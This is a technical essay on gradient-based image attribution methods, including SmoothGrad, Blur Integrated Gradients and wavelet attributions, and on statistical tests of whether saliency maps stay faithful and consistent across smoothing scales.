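A smoothed gradient describes a smoothed score, so it may misrepresent the score that the network computes. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that smoothing isn't guaranteed to represent the original gradient faithfully. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues try to measure this discrepancy with the explanation gap, which is the squared difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed scores, summed over the data. For many attribution methods, the implied smoothed score is never specified, so the researchers use a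 substitute measure, which is how much the method changes the average spatial frequency of the map.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | −27% |
| Same design with a smooth activation | 0.202 | 0.196 | −3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | −6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | less than 1% |

By this measure, SmoothGrad changes the map a great deal in a simple ReLU network and hardly at all in the vision transformer. The second row suggests training a network with a smooth activation instead of smoothing afterwards. Such a network's plain gradient maps already have less fine detail, and they have no explanation gap because they describe the network itself. But they don't explain an existing ReLU network, which is a different model.

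The substitute measure is poorly suited to localisation because shifting or rotating a map leaves it unchanged, which Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues count as an advantage. A method that moved all the evidence from the kettle to the stove could therefore have a gap of zero. We can infer from the small changes for ResNet-50 and the transformer that SmoothGrad barely changed the average fineness of their maps, but not whether the peaks stayed in place.

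Another problem is that the definition treats the plain gradient as perfectly faithful. In the example with two sines, SmoothGrad at 20% noise reduces pixel 1's attribution from 10, the plain gradient's value, to 1.35. But raising pixel 1 by 0.3 adds only 0.14 to the score, and SmoothGrad's prediction of 0.41 is much closer to this than the plain gradient's prediction of 3. Whether smoothing makes a map less faithful therefore depends on whether it is meant to describe the effect of tiny changes or of changes about the size of σ.

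SmoothGrad scores better than the plain gradient on tests that alter many pixels at once, at least when the tests ignore signs. Murphy and Shrestha found that SmoothGrad with 15% noise and 50 copies raised insertion minus deletion from 0.02 to 0.17 on ResNet-50 and from 0.07 to 0.33 on ViT-B/16. It also raised the share of positive attribution inside the object's outline from 49% to 57% on ResNet-50 and from 42% to 53% on ViT-B/16.

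Another of their tests removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the signed scores in each set correlate with the change in the network's output. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was practically zero on both networks, as it was for the plain gradient. The added noise may not be the cause, because the effect of removing a pixel depends on both the gradient at that pixel and how far its intensity moves, and neither method multiplies by that distance. Integrated gradients multiply by it, but their correlation was only 0.02. Reveal-IG had the highest correlation, at 0.08.

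More noise reliably makes a map more stable. If a pixel's derivative never exceeds $B$ in magnitude, changing the photograph by a total distance δ changes the pixel's expected SmoothGrad score by at most about $0.8\,B\delta/\sigma$. Doubling σ halves this limit for any network. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) identifies stability and sensitivity to the target as distinct factors in explanation quality, and the limit guarantees only stability. At a very large σ, the noise obscures the photograph, and the map would be almost the same for a kitchen as for a beach.

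## Blurring the input image to find the scale of the evidence

SmoothGrad's σ measures variation in pixel intensity, so its maps don't show how large a pattern must be for the network to use it. Blurring the photograph can show this, because a blur removes small patterns before large ones. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) turned this idea into an attribution method, Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*.

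### From a featureless image back to the photograph

The method starts from a copy of the photograph so blurred that it carries no information, and then reduces the blur in small steps until the original returns. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the class score at the current blurred image. It multiplies each pixel's derivative by the change in that pixel's intensity during the step, and adds the product to the pixel's total. If $L$ is the blurred photograph and $S$ the class score, pixel $i$ receives

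$$R_i=\int_{t_{\max}}^{0}\frac{\partial S}{\partial L_i}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial t}\,dt=\frac12\int_0^{t_{\max}}\frac{\partial S}{\partial L_i}\,\bigl(-\nabla^2L_i\bigr)\,dt.$$

The second form follows from the diffusion equation. Xu and colleagues have ¼ where this formula has ½, because they write the kernel as $e^{-r^2/\alpha}$ and call α its variance. A Gaussian of variance $t$ contains $e^{-r^2/(2t)}$, so α equals $2t$ and the variance in each direction is α/2.

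This method is integrated gradients along a different path, so the pixel attributions still add up to the change in output, in this case from the blurred image to the photograph. The same holds for any part of the path. For example, the attributions accumulated between σ = 6 and σ = 3 pixels add up to the class score at σ = 3 minus the class score at σ = 6. Plotting the class score against the blur is therefore enough to find the scale of the evidence, and the gradients are needed only to find where in the image it lies.

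### Each step restores a band of frequencies

A Gaussian blur multiplies a wave of frequency ω (in radians per pixel) by $e^{-\omega^2t/2}$. Reducing $t$ slightly restores the wave at the rate

$$\tfrac12\,\omega^2e^{-\omega^2t/2}.$$

As the blur is reduced, long waves return slowly because the blur had hardly weakened them, and short waves return slowly because the remaining blur still suppresses them. The rate is greatest at $\omega=\sqrt2/\sigma$, a wavelength of about 4.4σ. The rate varies with frequency in the same way as the response of the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a standard edge detector.

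The bands are wide and overlap. At σ = 3 pixels, waves between about 8 and 28 pixels long return at more than half the maximum rate. A wave 20 pixels long regains 17% of its strength before the blur falls to σ = 6 pixels, 47% between σ = 6 and σ = 3, and the remaining 36% after that. No other wavelength regains noticeably more than 47% between σ = 6 and σ = 3. Blur IG can therefore separate coarse evidence from fine evidence but can't measure the size of the evidence precisely.

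Contrast also affects the scale at which a feature receives credit. Suppose a photograph contains a bright spot of height 1 and standard deviation 2 pixels, and the class score rises from 0 to 1 as the spot's central brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The brightness passes through this range as the blur decreases from σ = 4 to σ = 2.4 pixels, so all the credit falls there. If the spot were twice as bright, the credit would fall between σ = 6 and σ = 4 pixels, although the spot would be no larger. Xu and colleagues likewise note that features with little variation in intensity disappear at smaller scales.

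The Laplacian also determines which pixels can receive credit. Near a straight edge between two plain areas, intensity changes fastest, as the blur increases, at a distance of σ on either side. At fine scales, the middle of a plain white kettle therefore gets almost no credit, even if the network depends on its colour. Xu and colleagues report that Blur IG emphasises shape, while integrated gradients emphasise colours that contrast with the baseline. In a picture of a baboon, Blur IG highlighted the outline of the head and limbs, while integrated gradients, with a grey version of the photograph as the baseline, highlighted the pink face.

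### Bridges, dogs and fine detail

Xu and colleagues applied the method to Inception-ResNet-v2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Most of the score accumulated between σ = 6 and σ = 3 for "steel arch bridge", and between σ = 3 and σ = 0 for "Maltese dog". If their σ is the square root of α, the kernel widths in pixels are about 30% smaller than these values. Dogs and bridges fill about the same share of the image in ImageNet photographs, so object size doesn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network needs fine detail to tell one breed from another.

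This explanation fits how the score works, because a class probability also depends on the rival classes. The network may already detect features of a small white dog in a blurred photograph, but the probability of "Maltese dog" stays low while other breeds also receive substantial probability. The result therefore concerns the evidence that distinguishes this breed from the others, and the evidence for "dog" could be much coarser. Blur may also lower the probability simply because the network was trained on few blurred photographs.

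The end of the path, where the dog's evidence lies, needs careful computation. The paper's sum takes equal steps in α. With 50 steps from a starting σ of 50 pixels, the last step would run from about σ = 7 pixels to 0 and include everything found for both the bridge and the dog. Separating the two takes many more steps, or equal steps in σ. The paper also uses a sampled Gaussian kernel, which Lindeberg showed is inaccurate when σ is below about one pixel. A wave 4 pixels long regains about 70% of its strength in that range.

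### Can a blur create evidence?

Xu and colleagues also argue for blurring because it can only remove features from an image, not add them. Attribution methods compare the photograph with altered versions of it. If an alteration only removes information, they reason, a change in the score shows that the information mattered, but if it adds something, the score may change because of a feature that was never in the photograph. A straight path from a noise image to the photograph passes through images with new extrema, which they blame for spurious marks around a starfish. They base their claim about blurring on the scale-space axioms, which Gaussian blur satisfies, and conclude that the explanations it produces are free of artefacts.

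Blurring an image never strengthens an existing maximum, but it can create a new one, so the conclusion that features only ever disappear is too strong for images. Xu and colleagues cite a paper by Lindeberg for the axioms, but that paper gives a complete account only for one dimension, and they illustrate their argument with a function of one variable, $x^2+1$.

Colour is another exception. Each colour channel satisfies the axioms on its own, but blurring a pattern of thin red and green stripes gives a dark yellow that appears nowhere in the original.

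The larger problem is that the axioms don't cover the network. Xu and colleagues took 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 classes, followed the network's top label along the path, and recorded the last wrong label before the correct one. For lemons, it was most often "ping-pong ball". Blurring had removed the lemon's texture and left a smooth, round object, so the network detected an object that wasn't in the photograph even though the blur had only removed detail. In a similar test with sound, the label for a violin recording changed to "synthesizer" and then "singing bowl" as the blur increased.

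Xu and colleagues take such labels as a sign that the path is natural, because a blurred lemon looks like a ping-pong ball. They respond to the worry about artefacts by arguing that other paths are worse. They measured how far the last wrong label was from the correct one in WordNet, a tree of concepts in which related concepts are close together. The average distance was 8.59 steps for Blur IG and 9.17 for integrated gradients with a noise baseline. Their statistical test implies a standard error of about 0.2 for the difference, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

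The difference is still small, and the tree measures meaning rather than appearance. By this measure, integrated gradients did better on lemons, because their most common wrong label was "jackfruit", another fruit. I think the comparison supports preferring blurring to noise, but not the claim that blurring's explanations contain no artefacts.

For an image of an eggnog carton, Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then found that the network classified similar containers without such a label as "water jug". This is more persuasive evidence for the location Blur IG highlighted, because it relies on the network's behaviour instead of how plausible the map looks.

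### How well the combined map localises

Blur IG adds up the credit from all scales to get a single map. Xu and colleagues compared such maps with bounding boxes on 9,684 ImageNet images, using a different network, and with lesion outlines on 141 images of diabetic retinas. AUC is the probability that a pixel inside the marked region scores higher than one outside it. F1 combines the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region with the share of the region that the map highlights.

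| Method | ImageNet AUC | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| Integrated gradients, noise baseline | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.293 |

XRAI divides the photograph into segments without using the network and combines the integrated gradients within each segment. This helps with large objects but, like Grad-CAM's coarse grid, is less suited to small lesions. Xu and colleagues count the retinal images as a success for Blur IG, but its lead in AUC is only 0.003, and both versions of integrated gradients have a higher F1. None of these figures measures whether the method finds the right scale.

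Murphy and Shrestha repeated the comparison on newer networks. The table shows averages over 1,000 ImageNet images, except for the share inside the outline, which is averaged over about 900.

| Measure | Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | Blur IG, ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients, ViT-B/16 | Blur IG, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, ignoring signs | 0.080 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.366 |
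| Share of positive attribution inside the object's outline | 52% | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Correlation between signed scores and the effect of removing random pixels | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

Blur IG ranks pixels much better, but its signed scores barely predict how removing those pixels changes the output. One likely reason is that each pixel in a blurred image represents a neighbourhood of the original. At σ = 10 pixels, that neighbourhood is more than 20 pixels across, so removing a single pixel from the photograph doesn't remove the evidence credited to it. Sarpong and Commey describe Blur IG's scores as no longer additive in the original pixel coordinates. The scores still add up to the change in output, but at coarse scales they aren't contributions of individual pixels of the photograph.

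### The starting blur is a baseline too

Xu and colleagues present Blur IG as a way to avoid choosing a baseline, but the user must still choose how much blur to start from. Murphy and Shrestha used σ = 10 pixels because σ = 50, the default in a public implementation, did worse on all their measures. At σ = 10, a wave 100 pixels long keeps 82% of its contrast, so the starting image still shows the layout of the scene. Blur IG assigns no attribution to evidence already visible in that image. Murphy and Shrestha's insertion and deletion tests also used an image blurred with σ = 10 as the background, which may have favoured this choice, although it can't directly explain the improvement on the other measures.

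Google Cloud offers a related option that interpolates linearly from a blurred image to the photograph. This restores all the missing frequencies at the same rate, so this version loses the information about scale.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the blur with a singular value decomposition. The method subtracts a black image from the photograph, breaks the result into patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row, and ranks the patterns by strength. Starting from the black image, the path adds the strongest patterns first. The highest point of the map fell on the object in 67% of ImageNet images, averaged over three networks, compared with 65% for Blur IG and 58% for integrated gradients.

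Going from coarse to fine was not enough by itself to produce a high score. Kim and colleagues also tried paths made from other decompositions, on three image collections and three networks. The insertion score minus the deletion score averaged 0.27 for a path made of cosine waves, 0.33 for wavelets and 0.40 for their own method. On the same data, Blur IG averaged 0.39 and the ordinary straight path 0.29, slightly more than the cosine path. They acknowledge that their path is optimal only for reconstructing the image, and that this doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

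The new path also lacks a direct measure of scale. A vertical line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide is a single pattern of strength 10, but a diagonal line of 100 pixels is 100 patterns of strength 1. In a photograph with stronger structures, the diagonal line would therefore return later, even though both lines are equally thin. The symmetry axiom of scale-space rules out such a preference for certain directions.

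### Attribution to wavelet coefficients

Blur IG gets its scale from the order in which detail returns as the blur is removed. A wavelet transform rewrites the image as a sum of patterns, each with its own position and size. The simplest version, the Haar transform, uses averages and differences. For a row of four pixels with intensities 9, 7, 3 and 5, the averages of the two pairs are 8 and 4, and half the differences within the pairs are 1 and −1. Repeating the step on 8 and 4 gives an average of 6 and half a difference of 2. The coefficients are 6, 2, 1 and −1, and they are enough to rebuild the row exactly. The 2 describes a contrast across all four pixels, while the 1 and the −1 each describe a contrast within one pair. In an image, the transform takes differences horizontally, vertically and diagonally.

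Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compute attributions for these coefficients instead of pixels, using one method based on SmoothGrad and another based on integrated gradients. Suppose an image has two pixels, with intensities 5 on the left and 3 on the right, and the score is the left pixel minus the right, which is 2. With a black baseline, ordinary integrated gradients give the left pixel 5 and the right one −3. The wavelet version of integrated gradients gives 0 to the average of the two pixels and 2 to the contrast between them, which better describes what the model uses.

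Both versions of integrated gradients pass through the same images here, because fading all the coefficients to zero fades all the pixels to zero without blurring the image. The scores also add up to the same change in output. Kasmi and colleagues prove this only for smooth wavelets, which would exclude Haar, but the restriction seems unnecessary. The rebuilt image is a weighted sum of the coefficients, so it has a derivative with respect to them whatever the wavelet's shape.

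On 1,000 ImageNet images and an EfficientNet classifier, the results were as follows.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.119 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| Wavelets with SmoothGrad | 0.419 | 0.097 |
| Wavelets with integrated gradients | 0.447 | 0.049 |

These differences are large, but how to interpret them depends on what the test inserts. A few coarse coefficients can restore a blocky but recognisable picture, which the same number of scattered pixels can't do. If the test inserts coefficients for one method and pixels for another, part of the advantage comes from the difference in units.

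To test the scale information itself, Kasmi and colleagues added up the attribution at each scale for an ordinary ResNet and for three trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause errors. On average over 1,000 images, the resistant networks relied more on coarse scales. Earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion by an independent method, filtering frequencies out of the images.

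Comparing networks is safer than interpreting the profile of any single one. When Kasmi and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, the version based on integrated gradients changed less than the other version. They attribute this to a bias toward low frequencies that even random networks have. The photographs may also contribute, because they usually have larger coefficients at coarse scales and the integrated-gradients version multiplies by those coefficients.

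The scale of a wavelet coefficient also depends on how the grid lines up with the image. In a row of four black pixels followed by four white ones, the Haar transform represents the edge with a single coefficient at the coarsest scale. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, coefficients appear at all three scales, and the finest accounts for about a quarter of their summed squares. A one-pixel shift can turn coarse evidence into partly fine evidence. Blur IG doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same Gaussian smoothing at every position.

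The type of wavelet should matter too. In the pictures by Kasmi and colleagues, Haar wavelets emphasise edges and the smoother Daubechies wavelets emphasise textures. Yet the insertion and deletion scores for images agreed to eight decimal places across three types of wavelet. Kasmi and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanation doesn't depend on the type of wavelet. But the coefficients divide the image differently for each type, so such close agreement is surprising and may mean that the test isn't sensitive to the choice.

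### Scale as part of the explanation

Other recent methods use scale in different ways. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) assigns its scores to shapes in the image and labels each shape with one of eight sizes, according to the fraction of the image it covers. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) uses scale to search very large images. Its program divides the image into 16 squares, replaces each with a coarse version and records how much the model's score changes. It then subdivides only the squares whose replacement changed the score by a large amount. On microscope slides with more than a billion pixels, the search took a median of 176 runs of the model.

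The search can miss evidence before it reports a final location. Danese and colleagues warn that if the image contains the same evidence twice, removing one copy may hardly change the score, so the program never searches inside that square. The coarse-scale result then determines what can appear at the fine scale.

Blur IG and the wavelet method keep the scales separate. If the fine-scale map peaks on the kettle and the coarse-scale map peaks on the stove, both peaks count as findings, because the network uses small details of the kettle and the broad shape of the stove. Researchers who study SmoothGrad have treated a similar change of ranking as an inconsistency and have tried to remove it by choosing one noise level or averaging over many.

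Adding the scales together can hide such a finding. Suppose a photograph of a face has two bright spots on the eyes, 12 pixels apart, each with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and the score equals the brightness at the bridge of the nose. As a very wide blur is reduced, light from both eyes raises the brightness there to 0.16 at σ = 3.7 pixels, and it then falls to 0.02 in the sharp photograph. Blur IG assigns this point +0.16 at coarse scales and −0.14 at fine scales, but the combined map shows only their sum, 0.02. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend a series of maps for anyone interested in scale.

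If every difference between scales counts as a finding, however, no difference can count against the method. Blur IG's claim about scale can be tested directly by blurring the bridge image to σ = 3 pixels and checking whether the class score is already high. There is no equally direct test of where the evidence lies at that scale. Covering part of the blurred image would partly test this, but the result would depend on the size of the patch.

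## Measuring whether maps agree across scales

Checking whether a finished attribution map marks the same place at every kernel width takes only arithmetic on the map, but the model has to be run again to find out where its evidence lies.

### A test for any map

We can blur the map with a geometric series of kernel widths, each √2 times the last. For a map of 224 × 224 pixels, σ could run from 1 to 32 pixels in eleven widths. Equal ratios make sense because the effect of a blur depends on how wide the kernel is relative to the blobs in the map. Going from σ = 1 to 2 pixels does to a small blob what going from 16 to 32 does to one sixteen times as wide. If the map has negative scores, we need to remove the signs at the same stage for every width.

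We can measure agreement by finding every peak at each width and linking it to its counterpart at the next width using the overlap of their support regions, as described earlier. We can then record how far each linked peak has moved, the width at which it merges or vanishes, and which peak is the highest. We can also record how many of the top 5% of pixels (2,509 pixels) stay in the top 5%, and what share of the total lies inside a region named in advance.

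These are the results for two of the ten steps on the kitchen map, which has a sharp spot on the kettle and a broad patch on the stove.

| Step in σ (pixels) | Highest point | Linked peaks | Overlap of the top 5% | Share in the left half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.8 | jumps 100 pixels to the stove | both stay within a pixel | 98% | stays at 9% |
| 22.6 to 32 | stays on the stove | the kettle's peak vanishes | 99% | rises from 11% to 15% |

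The top 5% of pixels hardly changes when the highest point jumps across the room, because most of those pixels were already on the stove. A high overlap therefore supports a claim about a region but doesn't test a claim about the peak. For that, we need to measure how the linked peak moves and the range of widths over which it is the highest. For a claim about a share of the total, we need to measure that share.

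The centre of mass doesn't work as a summary here. Smoothing a map with a symmetrical kernel doesn't move its centre of mass, except through losses at the border, so the measure would show no movement in either row of the table.

The 5% cut-off is also a choice. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) smoothed attribution maps of brain-image models with a single 4-mm kernel (FWHM) and tried cut-offs at the 0th, 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. Cut-offs above the 99th percentile left maps too sparse to read. Recomputing the overlap at two or three cut-offs takes almost no extra work.

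### Agreement that comes from the smoothing

People often summarise the similarity of two maps with a correlation. This is risky at wide kernels, because smoothing can give unrelated maps a strong positive or negative correlation.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two unrelated white-noise maps with $N=224^2$ pixels. Smooth both with σ and rescale them to mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is then about $r=\frac1N\sum_i X_iY_i$, which is zero on average. Since the maps are independent, its variance is

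$$\operatorname{Var}(r)\approx\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\rho(d_{ij})^2,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, and ρ is the correlation between two pixels of the same map at that distance. Two smoothed pixels are correlated because their kernels overlap. For Gaussian kernels this gives $\rho(d)=e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}$, whose square is $e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. Adding up the square over all the pixels around a given one gives approximately its integral over the plane, $2\pi\sigma^2$. There are $N$ pixels to start from, so

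$$\operatorname{Var}(r)\approx\frac{2\pi\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \operatorname{SD}(r)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\pi\sigma^2}{224^2}}\approx0.0112\,\sigma.$$

The standard deviation is 0.045 at σ = 4 pixels and 0.36 at σ = 32 pixels. A correlation of 0.3 would be more than six standard deviations from zero at σ = 4 and less than one at σ = 32.

*SpatialPack* (Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas, 2016) converts this variance into an effective sample size, $1+1/\operatorname{Var}(r)$. By this formula, the 50,176 pixels are equivalent to about 500 independent pixels at σ = 4 pixels and about 9 at σ = 32 pixels.

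The derivation replaces a sum with an integral, which is fine once σ exceeds about a pixel. It also ignores the borders and treats each map's mean and variance as known. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) describes the corresponding formula for time series as a first-order estimate. At σ = 32 pixels, a version of the formula that allows for the borders and for subtracting each map's own mean gives about 0.31 instead of 0.36. At σ = 4 pixels, the two versions give almost the same value.

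Overlap has the same problem. Two unrelated maps share, on average, 5% of their top 5% of pixels at any smoothing width. But the standard deviation of the overlap is about 2 percentage points at σ = 4 pixels and more than 15 at σ = 32 pixels, where the top 5% is often a single blob that either overlaps the other map's blob or misses it.

The calculation so far compares two different maps at one width. Comparing one map with itself at two widths is worse, because the two versions share all their data. For white noise smoothed with σ and with $k\sigma$, the expected correlation is

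$$\frac{2k}{1+k^2},$$

the same expression that gave the loss from a mismatched filter in a flat image. With steps of √2, pure noise correlates at 0.94 from one width to the next. A map whose neighbouring scales correlate at 0.94 has therefore shown nothing that noise wouldn't.

Agreement needs a baseline, especially at wide kernels. White noise is the easiest one, but real attribution maps are usually smoother than white noise even before blurring, so it underestimates how much they agree by chance. To address this problem in brain maps, Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, make artificial maps that are as smooth as the real one but have their patterns in random places. In one example, two activity maps from the same person had a correlation of 0.249, which they counted as significant because it lay outside the range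 produced by 1,000 artificial maps. For an attribution map on a flat image grid, a simple equivalent is to split the map into waves, keep each wave's strength and shift each wave at random.

Such artificial maps have blobs anywhere, while photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so two maps can agree just because both favour the centre. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which is about predicting where people look, uses a centred Gaussian stretched to the shape of the image as one baseline and discusses blurred random points as another. Comparing each map with maps of other photographs is also an option, and it keeps any bias toward the centre that the maps have.

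There is some direct evidence that smoothing can make maps from different models agree more. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist adversarial noise. As they averaged more noisy copies of the image in SmoothGrad, the ordinary network's maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the resistant network's plain gradient maps. They warn that users could wrongly conclude that the two networks behave alike. I think the warning is fair, though part of the increase could be real similarity that speckle in the unsmoothed maps had hidden.

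### A steady map may have nothing to do with the model

Suppose a program ignores the model and always returns a Gaussian bump in the centre of the image. Its peak never moves, merges or vanishes, and the top 5% is the same disc at every width. It passes the whole test. A map of edge strength can do nearly as well, because blurring a long, straight edge leaves the ridge on the edge. (Not every edge map is this steady: the outline of a round plate with a radius of 20 pixels collapses to a peak in the middle of the plate at about σ = 14 pixels.)

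Maps like these also do well on ordinary localisation scores. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) reports that a plain box in the centre of the image had a localisation error of 46.3% on ImageNet, compared with 41.7% for gradient maps.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They used a network that detects AI-generated photographs, and 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited a known region. They ran the usual attribution methods and three controls that don't use the network. The table shows how often each map's highest point fell in the edited region, and how much more the network's score dropped when they removed the highlighted areas than when they removed areas ranked at random.

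| Map | Peak in the edited region | Extra drop in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Edges of the photograph | 65% | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) |
| Occlusion | 60.5% | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) |
| Centre of the photograph | 56% | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) |
| Random | 7.5% | 0 by definition |

The edge map scores higher than occlusion on localisation, but removing what it highlights has no clear effect on the network. A good localisation score can therefore come from where editing tools put their edits.

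A centred bump is less likely to score well in the grid experiments described earlier. On a 2 × 2 grid of photographs, it gives each photograph a quarter of the total attribution, which is chance level for the share that Rao and colleagues compute. Randomising the model's weights is another control.

Instability is no proof of unfaithfulness either, since a network can use different evidence at different scales, as noted for Blur IG.

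### Removing a patch that matches the kernel

To test whether the model relies on the area around a peak, we have to change that part of the photograph and measure how the score changes. The changed region should match the size of the kernel. A peak at σ = 16 pixels reflects an average over a wide neighbourhood, so changing three pixels in the middle can't test it.

A square of width $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{12}$ along each axis, so the square that matches a Gaussian kernel has

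$$w=\sqrt{12}\,\sigma\approx3.5\,\sigma.$$

The square used to test a peak is about 3 pixels wide for σ = 1 pixel and 16 pixels wide for σ = 4.5 pixels. The test involves replacing the square around the peak with a neutral fill and recording the drop in the class score, then doing the same at random places, at the centre of the photograph and on its strongest edge. The result supports the claim only if the drop at the peak is clearly larger than at all of these.

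In the kitchen map, the size of the removed square determines which peak appears to matter more. Suppose the model adds up the contributions of its pixels, and the map shows those contributions exactly. Removing a 3-pixel square lowers the score by 7.6 at the kettle and 3.6 at the stove, while removing a 16-pixel square lowers it by 25 at the kettle and 84 at the stove. Each size confirms the peak found at its own kernel width, so someone who tested the narrow peak with the wide square would wrongly reject it.

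In a real network, a small patch can miss the evidence altogether, as in the earlier kettle example. Bansal and colleagues found this with a tennis ball on a plain background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave a blank map. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch size until it was larger than the ball.

Matching squares also become very coarse. At σ = 32 pixels, each square is 111 pixels wide and only four fit into a 224-pixel photograph without overlapping, so the test can do little more than distinguish one quarter of the picture from another.

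The choice of fill also affects the result. Kuturin and colleagues first measured the drops by replacing regions with blurred ones. On an earlier version of their detector, switching to the average colour reversed the sign of a whole family of methods' advantage. A peak that appears with only one kind of fill is weak evidence. The model's output must also be able to change. That earlier detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map beat a random one on it. On the improved detector, 12 of 17 maps beat a random one.

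Insertion and deletion tests are the usual alternative, but they are poorly suited to comparing maps across scales. They use only the ranking of the pixels, and the result depends on how scattered the top pixels are. When Muzellec and colleagues tested random maps as a control, blobs scored 0.205 on deletion (lower is better) and scattered pixels scored 0.138. The plain gradient scored 0.127, only slightly better than the random scattered pixels. Blurring a map turns scattered pixels into blobs, so it could worsen the deletion score even if the map still marked the right place. To compare kernel widths fairly, we could remove squares of one fixed size instead of single pixels, ranking the squares by their average attribution in each map.

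### What researchers have measured

Bansal and colleagues made the first systematic study of how attribution maps change with their settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and changed one setting at a time. In the table, similarity is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical maps. The number after ± is the typical standard deviation, across settings, of the error in locating the object in a single photograph.

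| Setting changed | Similarity, GoogLeNet | Similarity, ResNet-50 | Localisation error, GoogLeNet | Localisation error, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.27 ± 0.14 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| Occlusion: patch of 52, 53 or 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.35 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| Occlusion: patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
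| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.30 ± 0.16 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.24 ± 0.15 | 0.27 ± 0.19 |

LIME hides random groups of similar neighbouring pixels, and Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area that removes the class score when blurred. Changing the random seed alone altered both methods' maps considerably. In the occlusion rows, which are the most relevant to smoothing, a one-pixel change in the patch left the maps almost identical but still changed the localisation error by about 0.1, probably because a box drawn around thresholded scores can change abruptly. Average accuracy over the dataset showed little of this variation.

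The SmoothGrad row seems to conflict with the original advice that maps change little beyond 50 copies. Bansal and colleagues agree that maps can look stable to the eye while their pixel values differ, and a claim about the exact peak depends on those values.

They also varied two settings that act as scales, SmoothGrad's noise (10%, 20% and 30%) and the blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation (5, 10 and 30). A larger blur radius made the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 more scattered, but made those of the noise-resistant version smoother and more compact. The effect of a larger radius on one network therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another.

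Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, kept the settings fixed and changed the network, comparing maps of chest X-rays before and after the last stage of training. They used 2,430 images that all three of their networks classified correctly both times. Overlap is the area that both highlighted regions cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Movement is how far the centre of mass shifts, as a percentage of the image diagonal.

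| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Movement, LayerCAM | Movement, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 10.1% | 13.8% |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, although both methods are variants of Grad-CAM. The choice of measure matters just as much, since ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap with both methods but the highest correlation between its maps. Elangovan and Ting conclude from the movement figures that the networks largely keep looking at the same anatomy. That seems generous to me, since a movement of 9% of the diagonal is 28 pixels on a 224-pixel image. Overlap also depends on region size, so two unrelated regions that each cover half the image would have an overlap of about 0.33.

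*READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video models, similarly found on 300 clips that the better method depended on the measure. MambaLRP's highest point fell inside the marked object more often, but the study's own method placed a larger share of its positive score there.

Other researchers vary a setting and report only average scores, which can stay the same while individual peaks move. Kim and colleagues found that the results of their coarse-to-fine method were generally stable when they varied the overlap between stages of its path from 0.3 to 0.5.

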